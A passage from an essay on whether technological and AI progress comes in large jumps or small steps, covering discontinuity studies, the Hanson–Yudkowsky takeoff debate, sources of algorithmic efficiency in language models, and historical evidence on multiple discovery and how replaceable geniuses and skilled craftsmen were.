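Of the trends, 32% had at least one large, robust discontinuity. These jumps accounted for an average of 14% of total progress across all trends, and 38% in the trends that had any. The researchers chose trends in which they suspected jumps, so they consider their figures a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even in this sample, most progress did not come from clear jumps of a century or more, though some of it may have come from smaller or less certain ones.

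Neither of the two AI trends had a discontinuity of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, a result often treated as the start of modern AI. However, the contest had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with, and a ten-year jump is large in a fast-moving field.

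Estimating how common discontinuities are requires a sample of technologies that weren't chosen for having them. The forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the sample. He then assumed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

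Sempere's approach avoids AI Impacts' selection bias but relies on judgement where AI Impacts had measurements. He mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. For AI, he raised the figure from 10% to 30% but admitted that he had no principled basis for doing so.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, debated how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. A central question was whether progress would come in a few large steps or many small ones, because a research team that made a large enough step could get far ahead of everyone else.

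Hanson restated his case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He starts from research showing that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. The best locomotives, for example, have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well, which spreads its benefits over time. He sees no sign that AI differs from other fields, so he expects many teams to advance together.

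Yudkowsky thought that a better design, or "architecture", could matter far more than accumulated knowledge and specialised parts. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he argued that AlphaGo Zero, a new program for the board game Go, supported this view. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities.) Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had built the program without giving it any human games to learn from. It learned by playing against itself and was better than any human after three days.

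He concluded from this that centuries of human Go knowledge had been unnecessary, although Hanson saw the need for such knowledge as a barrier to rapid progress. He also concluded that one laboratory had got far ahead without needing components from many other firms, and that within about two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them.

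Hanson conceded that AlphaGo, the earlier version of the program, was "a lump", but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. By analogy, he argued that one big earthquake should barely change anyone's estimate of how often they happen, though two in quick succession would be stronger evidence. He added that Go is a single narrow task. Software for broad tasks usually combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any AI that could do most human work.

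The earthquake analogy is a good answer to the claim that one striking success shows AI progress to be unusually lumpy. But seismologists know the typical size of earthquakes from many records, whereas the typical size of advances in AI was still in dispute. Hanson's point about narrow tasks is less convincing now that a single language model can translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems.

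Yudkowsky had asked what evidence could change Hanson's mind before it was too late, and Hanson proposed a test based on citations. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if AI research is lumpier than other fields, its citations should be concentrated in fewer papers. In most disciplines, the distribution of citations follows nearly the same curve once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent AI research to fit that curve too.

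Hanson acknowledged a weakness in the test: citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the three best advances in one field improve performance 100-fold, 10-fold and 2-fold, and those in another improve it by 3%, 2% and 1%. If researchers cite papers purely by rank, both fields will have the same distribution of citations, although the first is far lumpier. The similarity between fields would then not be evidence that they are equally lumpy. Hanson thought it unlikely that citations work this way, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more informative.

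### Crowded fields

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over Hanson's side of the argument. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his reason for expecting smooth progress. If someone can build an impressive machine now, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. Many companies competing to improve a product won't overlook an easy change that makes it ten times better, so large gains should remain mainly where few people have been looking.

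Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Brains had grown for hundreds of millions of years with modest results, and then one more increase, proportionally about as large as the one from monkeys to chimpanzees, led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology. A company that had never had a sales department might also see sales soar when it opened one, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects their usefulness to improve more steadily.

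The AI Impacts cases partly support his view. Particle accelerators and long-distance telecommunications attracted sustained investment, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. The Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* set records that few others had a reason to pursue.

Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are a harder case. Physicists had worked on them since 1911. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity in an unexpected class of ceramics, which set off a rush of experiments, and the 140-year jump came the next year. The record temperature had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and the rate then increased to almost 6 degrees a year. Existing theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, which may have kept people from searching in the right place. So many people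 can work in a field and still neglect its most promising area.

That makes the boundary of a field hard to draw. Before AlphaGo, few people were working on Go programs with anything like DeepMind's resources, but a great many were working on neural networks, which AlphaGo used. In 2021 Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from unusually little practice, as a jump in an area where DeepMind had already made a substantial effort. Christiano's view predicts nothing if people can redraw the boundary after every jump, for example by replying that learning from so little practice was a small speciality. A fair test would count the researchers and their budgets before the jump.

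### The two changes behind most of the measured gains

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether AI progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that efficiency improved at a rate that amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind that gain.

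They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Going back to an older way of representing word order increased the compute needed by 44%. Going back to an older activation function, the simple formula applied to signals inside the network, increased it by 17%. Different schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps changed it by less than 5%. The largest increase, 87%, came from undoing changes to how and where the network rescales its internal signals.

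Four improvements made since the original Transformer of 2017 together raised efficiency 1.33-fold. If their separate gains had multiplied, as most earlier work assumed, the increase would have been 3.55-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing how much engines have improved by putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate the improvement.

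Together, the tested changes, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made the small model 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each token, raises the total to about 76-fold. That still left a 290-fold gap unexplained.

To explain it, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed summary of what came before. In a Transformer, a calculation called attention lets each token draw directly on any earlier one. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly poor level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. They estimated the advantage at about 77-fold for the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

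The other large change corrected a mistake about how to spend compute. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much data.

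In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and training data should grow about equally, so 100 times the compute should go toward a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after a model trained that way. Later researchers traced the error in the earlier findings to small test models, an incomplete count of their parameters, and a warm-up phase of fixed length at the start of training.

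The mistake hardly mattered until training runs became very large. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Chinchilla rule saves about a fifth of the compute at 10^20 operations, but makes training about 18 times as efficient at 10^24. That may explain why the correction took two years. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also notes that finding the error required many expensive runs.

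Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these results to a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Because the gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each gain's share of the total.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes assumed to help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
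| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. On this evidence, algorithmic progress in language models came mostly in a few large steps, as it did in many of the classical algorithms that Sherry and Thompson studied. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times the reconstructed gain. Better data, errors in the extrapolation, or many small improvements that nobody tested could explain the difference.

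Even the 88% may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture of experts grows with compute, and one of them estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations. If that estimate is right and the other figures stay the same, three changes account for about 97% of a larger total, and the Transformer's share falls to about 63%.

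### How one invention can look like steady progress

If two inventions did most of the work, it may seem odd that measured efficiency rose so steadily. The explanation is that compute was growing all the time. Gundlach and colleagues fitted both designs with the equation

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each design. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. For a Transformer without the later improvements, it was 0.089, so those improvements hardly changed how the design responds to scale.

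Now suppose a developer trains an LSTM with ten times as much compute as before. To match it, a Transformer needs only 10^(0.067/0.093), or about 5.2, times its previous compute, so the Transformer's advantage has grown by a factor of 10/5.2, or about 1.9.

If compute grows fourfold a year, it rises tenfold every 20 months, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles in that time. Efficiency measured against the LSTM then rises by about 39 log percent a year, slightly faster than Moore's law, even if nobody has had a new idea since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this effect at 49 log percent (63%) a year. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same models do not become more efficient from year to year.

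In this example, researchers made one discovery, and growing budgets kept increasing its value. Efficiency therefore rose every year, which an analyst could mistake for a steady stream of discoveries. Whether progress comes in large or small steps depends on scale, since the Transformer is a modest improvement at 10^16 operations and an enormous one at 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small models, algorithms might have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give.

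The main weakness of this account is that it extrapolates from experiments at roughly 10^16 to 10^17 operations to budgets about 100,000 times larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, gives a total gain from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two large changes account for most of the progress throughout that range, but the size of the Transformer's advantage is very uncertain.

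The estimate may also be too large because researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at scale and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both designs, but they acknowledge a more thorough search might find settings that narrow the gap.

### Data and the nanoGPT speedrun

The experiments also left out changes in training data. The researcher Beren Millidge, whose argument Byrnes discusses, thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He compares two freely available models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3, which have nearly identical designs and training methods. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes this almost entirely to more data and data that better suits the tasks people test.

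Patel and Han's experiment supports him at small scale, since better data raised efficiency more than better models did. Their oldest dataset, from 2019, consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. The 2025 dataset drew on a far larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. But one newer dataset, the Pile, did worse than the 2019 one, possibly because its legal opinions, patents and computer code were little help on a test of general English questions.

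Progress in data seems to come in smaller steps than progress in model design. Data improves through better filtering and through the many examples that companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write. Millidge estimates that two leading suppliers of such data each have revenues of about $1 billion a year. This resembles Hanson's picture of many specialised contributions, although here the contributions all go into one general model.

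Millidge's claim contradicts the finding on Transformers less directly than it may seem to, because Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed texts, which better training data improves only slightly, while Millidge is concerned with performance on useful tasks. The periods also differ, since most of Millidge's examples come from after 2022. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering out poor data helped when compute was scarce but did harm when it was plentiful, which supports Patel and Han's suspicion about data selection in large models.

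The nanoGPT speedrun is the clearest case of small changes adding up. In this public contest, which began in May 2024, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. At one stage, 21 innovations had cut the training time 15-fold, an average gain of about 14% each. They affected nearly every part of the process, including attention, the rule for updating parameters, and the precision of the arithmetic. One contestant gained 9% just by installing a newer version of the software library PyTorch.

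The gains have become harder to find. According to an analysis posted in response to Byrnes, each doubling of the number of records cut training time by a factor of about 1.7 up to the twelfth record and about 1.4 after that. Some of the methods also have a limit, because programmers can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

The contest started from a Transformer, so its results exclude the switch from LSTMs, the largest step in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Their study started from the LSTM but ended in 2023, so it missed many later refinements. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core training method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. That rate is respectable for a technology but far below most estimates of AI's software progress.

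Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better training methods for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5, and better data for 8. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show that costs could have fallen this far without another step as large as the Transformer.

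Large, scale-dependent steps may also become easier to find as compute budgets grow. In a small experiment, a careless version of a new design can easily lose to a well-tuned old one. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a very bad version would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. If so, recognising the Transformer, the invention that contributed most to the measured progress, might have taken less insight each year as compute grew.

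## What it means to say that a genius mattered

Even if one invention accounts for most of a field's progress, its inventor may not have been essential. "Genius" can mean unusual ability, unusually large output, being first, or being hard to replace, and people often have some of these qualities without the others. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, points out that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought telephone applications to the US Patent Office on the same day. Bell got the patent, but the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time without him. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, had extraordinary ability and was first to many results, but many of them were unknown after his death and other people had to rediscover them.

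"General progress" can also mean different things: that practitioners become more skilled, that there are more of them, or that they share better tools. The adding machine in the Burroughs test made a clerk faster but no better at arithmetic. A firm that hires twice as many clerks also gets more sums done without any rise in skill. These explanations can overlap with genius, since one exceptional person may have designed the tool everyone else uses.

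Whether a genius caused an advance depends only on how hard they were to replace. Their counterfactual contribution is how much later the advance would have come, or how much worse it would have been, without them. If it would have come just as soon and been just as good, they did not speed it up, however brilliant or productive they were. Nobody can observe this contribution directly, but researchers can get closer to it by studying what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies unexpectedly.

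### The heroic view and the case from multiple discovery

Thomas Carlyle gave the best-known statement of the heroic view in his 1840 lectures, where he called the history of the world the biography of great men. Francis Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869) attributed outstanding achievement largely to inherited ability. Herbert Spencer objected that a society must produce a great man before he can change it. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether he caused the change, because a person whom society produced may still be hard to replace. The philosopher William James made roughly this reply in 1880. He thought that a person with an unusual brain could have an idea nobody else would have had, and that society then kept or rejected it.

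The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber attacked Galton's theory. He found that great thinkers and artists cluster in golden ages, such as classical Athens, and Simonton notes that these periods begin and end far too quickly for changes in heredity to explain them. This is a strong objection to heredity as an explanation of when geniuses appear, but it does not show that they were replaceable, because Athens's achievements may have depended on both favourable conditions and individuals such as Aristotle.

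Kroeber's other argument, from 1917, was that several people often make the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and at least four chemists found versions of the periodic law. Sociologists call such cases "multiples", and discoveries that only one person makes "singletons". In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiples. They thought inventions become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are interested in the problem.

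The sociologist Robert K. Merton went further in a 1961 paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to be singletons. His evidence included Cavendish's lost results, which might have looked like singletons if Cavendish had published them, but which others later found without his help. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton also cited scientists' fear of being beaten to a result. Researchers who hurry to publish evidently believe someone else is close behind, so many apparent singletons may be multiples that the first publication cut short.

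Merton did not think that discoveries were inevitable under all conditions. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed. When two people made the same discovery, five people might have been working on it, or five hundred. He warned that if funders paid only one group to work on each problem, to avoid duplication, discoveries that had seemed inevitable might not happen.

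### What the lists of multiples leave out

Two people can make "the same" discovery and still contribute different things. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines a multiple as people independently arriving at a "similar" theory or invention, so their versions can differ considerably. Classes today use Leibniz's version of calculus. Without him, calculus would have come just as early, but in Newton's version, which was so awkward that, by Simonton's account, it held back English mathematics for more than a century.

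Other multiples were not fully independent. In the eighteenth century, Chester Moore Hall designed a lens that largely removed colour distortion, which Newton had believed impossible, but he kept it secret. John Dollond patented a similar lens about thirty years later, after hearing of Hall's. Even if Dollond had worked out every detail himself, knowing that a solution existed would have been a large advantage.

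Automated searches can have the same problem. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used citation patterns to look for papers that reported the same discovery. The researchers checked 80 papers and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. But in 30 of those, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, which leaves 34 with an independent counterpart.

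Many multiples are also far apart in time. Simonton cites a study in which only a fifth occurred within a year of each other, and more than a third were a decade or more apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in the 1860s, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Kroeber wrote that Mendelian heredity was discovered in 1900 "because it could have been discovered only then", but Mendel had already discovered it. Long gaps are still useful for estimating how much difference a discoverer made. This one suggests that Mendel was about 35 years ahead of anyone else, but hardly anyone used his work in the meantime, so genetics might have begun at about the same time without him.

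The most serious problem is that a list of multiples leaves out singletons, so it can't show how common multiples are. Simonton reports that singletons outnumber all multiples combined, and that the number of discoverers per discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern chance produces when an unlikely event has many opportunities to happen. If possible discoveries have one discoverer on average, 37% have none, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more.

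Simonton rejects the idea that discoveries are inevitable. If the Poisson model is right, it counts against the claim that each discovery had to come when it did, since the same process leaves many possible discoveries unmade. But the pattern doesn't show that individual discoverers were hard to replace. It can arise when many people each have a small chance of success, in which case removing any one of them would make little difference.

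The pattern itself is in dispute. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) examined several collections of multiples, including 624 breakthroughs from the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, and found that the number of discoverers per discovery follows a power law. A few discoveries have many more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict, as one might expect if researchers crowd onto the problems that look most important.

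Evidence on how often scientists get "scooped" avoids some of the bias in historical lists. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several studies in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being scooped over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery by more than one team.

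Clancy uses these figures to estimate roughly how replaceable researchers are. If a researcher abandons an idea and each year there is a 2–3% chance that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67%. The estimate assumes that a project takes a year and that the annual chance stays constant, although that chance could rise as knowledge accumulates or fall as researchers move on to other topics.

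If one researcher misses an idea, another seems more likely to find it when the idea is important. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on proteins that several teams had solved received more citations. If an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after 20 years is 12%. Merton's claim is therefore more plausible for major discoveries than for ordinary papers. Clancy makes an exception for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people have a reason to look for them.

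### One genius as many scientists

Merton thought that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who took part in at least 32 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one scientist. It took 30 other people to make the contributions to them that Kelvin made himself. Merton found that most of the greatest scientists had similar records, including Newton, Galileo and Michael Faraday.

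The greatest scientists have many co-discoverers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that geniuses mainly see what others cannot, because a person with unique insight should have few. Simonton's explanation is that someone who makes more discoveries has more chances to duplicate somebody else's. Thirty people matched Kelvin on some of his results, but those were by definition results that other people could reach, so they don't show how replaceable he was in the work that only he did.

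Merton also thought that ideas have more effect when one person brings them together. Other writers had anticipated many of Sigmund Freud's ideas, but it took Freud to get psychologists to pay attention to them as a group. Great scientists may also teach others which problems are worth pursuing. Of 55 American Nobel laureates, 34 had worked under an earlier laureate when they were young. But leading scientists also choose promising assistants, so some of the 34 might have done equally well elsewhere.

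### Unequal output and unequal credit

A small share of scientists produces a large share of the work. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the contributions of each author in an index of chemistry research and a history of important discoveries in physics. He found that the number of authors with n contributions falls roughly in proportion to 1/n². For every 100 people with one contribution, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. In Simonton's worked example, which stops at ten contributions per person, the 30 most productive of 155 people account for almost half the total.

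The exact form of the law is less certain than the inequality it describes. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) notes that Lotka fitted a straight line to a graph with logarithmic axes, a method that later statisticians found unreliable. He also credited joint papers only to the senior author, which probably exaggerated the output of people who ran large laboratories.

Equally able scientists can produce very different numbers of papers. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published a model of "cumulative advantage", in which success makes further success more likely. Lotka's law is a special case of this model. In a simpler version, two equally able scientists start with one paper each, and the chance that either writes the next one is proportional to the number they already have. Whoever writes the third paper then has a two-in-three chance of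 writing the fourth. In the long run, there is an even chance that one of them ends up with at least three times as many papers as the other. If either had been absent at the start, the other could have had the successful career.

Credit is unequal for a related reason. Famous scientists tend to get more recognition than unknown ones for similar work, which Merton called "the Matthew effect" after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Nobel laureates described the effect in interviews even though they benefited from it. One said people saw his name on a joint paper and forgot the other authors. A British scientific association once rejected a paper by Lord Rayleigh because his name was missing, then found merit in it after learning he had written it.

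Recognition also brings resources. Six American universities trained 22% of the country's doctoral graduates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of those who later won Nobel Prizes. These universities probably both attracted better students and gave them better equipment, teachers and contacts, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

Fame can misallocate credit, but it can also draw attention to good ideas. In the late 1960s, a typical chemist read only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals. A famous scientist whose name gets a good idea noticed ten years earlier has made a real contribution, even if an unknown colleague had the idea first. But that contribution depends on reputation, and another scientist with the same reputation could have made it.

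### A model of the delay

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate. K groups are looking for the same result. Each ordinary group has a constant chance λ per year of finding it, and one exceptional person, who counts as a group, has a rate m times as high. The expected wait is one divided by the combined rate, so removing the exceptional person adds

1/[λ(K − 1)] − 1/[λ(K − 1 + m)] = m / [λ(K − 1)(K − 1 + m)]

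years to it. This equals the chance that the exceptional person would have been first multiplied by how long the others would then have needed. The table assumes that λ is 0.1 and m is 10, so an ordinary group would need ten years on average and the exceptional person one.

| Groups (K) | Chance that the exceptional person is first | Delay without that person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 9.1 years |
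| 6 | 67% | 16 months |
| 21 | 33% | 2 months |
| 101 | 9% | 3 days |

The person is equally talented in every row, but the delay shrinks from nine years to three days. In a crowded field of 20 ordinary groups, even someone who could find the result instantly would bring it forward by only six months.

The model also separates the three kinds of general progress. With 21 groups, doubling the number of ordinary groups reduces the delay from two months to 18 days. Doubling the ordinary groups' skill has the same effect, so we can't tell from the date of a discovery which of them happened. Shared tools that double everyone's speed, including the exceptional person's, reduce the delay to one month.

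Fast communication can make a replaceable person look unique. Suppose that an exceptional person finds a result first while 20 other groups are working on the same problem. The chance that at least one of them also finds it before hearing the news is 86% if news takes a year to reach them, but 15% if it takes a month. The person is equally replaceable in both cases. Simonton reports that the average gap between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about two years in the twentieth. A low rate of duplicate discoveries today may partly reflect how quickly researchers hear of each other's results.

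These results rest on strong assumptions:

- **The groups succeed or fail independently.** If they are all waiting for the same instrument, several may succeed soon after it arrives, and losing one person costs little. If they all share a mistaken belief that the exceptional person does not, the others may take far longer than the formula implies. Superconductor research before 1986 may have been like this.
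- **Other groups can reach the result.** With K = 1, the formula divides by zero and the delay is infinite. In practice, new groups might join later, so the true delay would depend on when they did.
- **λ is known and constant.** Suppose K is 2 and λ is equally likely to be 0.19 or 0.01. Its average is still 0.1, but the average delay rises from 9 years to 48, because the difficult case takes so long.
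- **Nobody replaces the missing person.** If an ordinary group takes over the exceptional person's post and equipment, the delay for K = 2 falls from 9.1 years to 4.1.
- **The person does not affect the others.** A famous scientist may attract people to a problem, in which case removing the scientist also lowers K, or may scare competitors away.

The formula also covers only timing. It would treat Newton's calculus and Leibniz's as the same result.

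### Darwin, Einstein and Field

Charles Darwin had written an essay on natural selection by 1844 but still had not published it in 1858, when he received a letter from Alfred Russel Wallace setting out essentially the same theory. Both men had read Thomas Malthus on population, and, as Brooke notes, both came from a country full of industrial competition, where a popular book had already made evolution a topic of debate. Without Darwin, publication of the basic principle would therefore have been delayed very little, if at all. But Wallace was not completely independent of Darwin, whose account of his voyage on the *Beagle* had helped inspire Wallace to travel.

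Darwin seems to have mattered more to the acceptance of evolution than to the discovery of natural selection. When friends presented his and Wallace's work together in July 1858, hardly anyone took notice. *On the Origin of Species*, published the following year, changed biology because it supported the idea with evidence Darwin had collected over two decades. Wallace might have written a comparable book, but probably later. Patrick Matthew had described natural selection in 1831, but in an appendix to a book on timber for ships, and his account had even less effect.

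Albert Einstein's two theories of relativity show that a person can be replaceable in one problem and much less so in another. Special relativity, from 1905, concerns space and time for observers in steady motion. Hendrik Lorentz had already found its central equations, and Henri Poincaré published very similar mathematics in the same month that Einstein submitted his paper. Einstein's version was clearer and did not need the ether, the invisible medium that physicists thought carried light. Without him, physicists would have had the mathematics at about the same time, and his interpretation perhaps some years later.

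General relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, had far fewer people working towards it. Einstein spent much of the period from 1907 to 1915 on the problem. David Hilbert reached closely related equations in November 1915, but he began serious work on the problem after hearing Einstein lecture on it that summer, so his work is weak evidence of what would have happened without Einstein. In the 1950s and 1960s, Richard Feynman and other physicists found another route to the equations, starting from the quantum theory of particles. They already knew the answer they were looking for, but their work suggests that the theory would eventually have appeared without Einstein. A delay of decades is plausible, though nobody can measure it.

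Cyrus Field had made his money selling paper and was neither a scientist nor an engineer. He brought persistence and an ability to raise money to the Atlantic telegraph, and he obtained help from the British and American governments. Few people were ready to take his place. The main rival project was an overland line through Alaska and Siberia, which Western Union began in 1865 and gave up after Field's cable succeeded in 1866. If Western Union could have finished that line, Field brought telegraph service between America and Europe forward by a few years at most, though an Atlantic cable might still have taken many more years without him.

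Field therefore fits the causal sense of genius better than the usual one. The outstanding intellect on the project was William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who worked on how signals travel through long cables and built an instrument sensitive enough to detect them. Anyone who chose the essential person by intelligence would have picked Thomson and overlooked Field.

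## Exceptional and ordinary contributors in industry and science

Cases such as Einstein and Field can't show how much progress in general depends on rare people, because historians remember them for being unusual. Studies of whole groups of inventors, regions or scientists are better evidence. In industry, they suggest that early growth depended on a small skilled minority of the workforce that was still far larger than the handful of famous inventors. In science, leading researchers seem to matter more, though others take over much of their work after they are gone.

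### Inventors and the craftsmen behind them

In 1765, while working on a more efficient steam engine, James Watt wrote to his partner John Roebuck that his main difficulty was always "smith-work". He could not find enough people able to make and fit the parts. The engine needed a very accurately bored cylinder, which the ironmaster John Wilkinson knew how to make. Watt also relied on talented employees such as William Murdoch.

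Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, distinguish three kinds of contributor. Major inventors make the breakthroughs, "tweakers" improve them and adapt them to new uses, and "implementers" build, install and repair the machines. Meisenzahl and Mokyr argue that Britain's main advantage was its tens of thousands of tweakers and implementers. These were engineers, millwrights, instrument makers and similar workers, in roughly the top 3 to 5% of the labour force by skill.

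Meisenzahl and Mokyr think the Industrial Revolution needed both inventors and skilled craftsmen. Europe had had sophisticated craftsmen since the late Middle Ages without industrialising, and many of Leonardo da Vinci's inventions remained curiosities because nobody could build them well enough.

If inventors and craftsmen depended on each other in this way, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of progress each group caused. For example, if output is proportional to the quality of the inventions multiplied by the quality of the workmanship, doubling both quadruples output. Doubling only one doubles output, so removing either improvement would halve the final output.

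Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected biographies of 759 people born between 1660 and 1830 who had improved some technology, in order to learn about the less famous inventors. All were men except Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone. Of the roughly 450 people whose education they could trace, two thirds had served an apprenticeship and a quarter had attended university. Four in ten of the 759 never took out a patent, so historians who study only patents would overlook many of these people.

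Mowery (2012), in *Comment on "The Rate and Direction of Invention"*, points out that the sample includes only people successful enough to appear in biographical dictionaries and similar sources. Nobody knows how many others tried to improve machines and failed. He also finds the line between tweakers and inventors unclear, since many people may have been both at different times.

There is no comparable French or German sample either, so the data can't show that Britain had more skilled craftsmen than its rivals. The evidence for that comes mostly from contemporaries. A Swiss visitor wrote in 1727 that English workmen were not inventive but were excellent at improving what the French and Germans had invented. Continental employers seem to have agreed, since they recruited British mechanics in large numbers even though British law prohibited them from emigrating until 1824.

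### Where English industry grew

If skilled craftsmen were essential, industry should have grown fastest where they were most common. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) tested this in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* by comparing English counties. Industry grew in places that started with low wages and high mechanical skills, while literacy, banks and proximity to coal explained little of the growth.

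In an earlier version of the study, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) used the 1851 census, which recorded people's ages and occupations, because nobody had counted mechanics in the 1790s. For each of 41 counties, they calculated the share of men born there and then in their sixties who worked as mechanics or toolmakers. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships around 1800. That share, together with wages in the 1760s and access to markets, accounted for about 70% of the variation between counties in textile employment in 1831.

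A county with a 10% larger share of mechanics had about a 20% larger share of textile workers. A county with 10% lower wages had an almost 90% larger share of textile workers, but wages differed much less between counties than skills did. Gloucestershire dominated English wool production in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics. By 1851 it had lost its place to the factories of West Yorkshire, a county with many mechanics.

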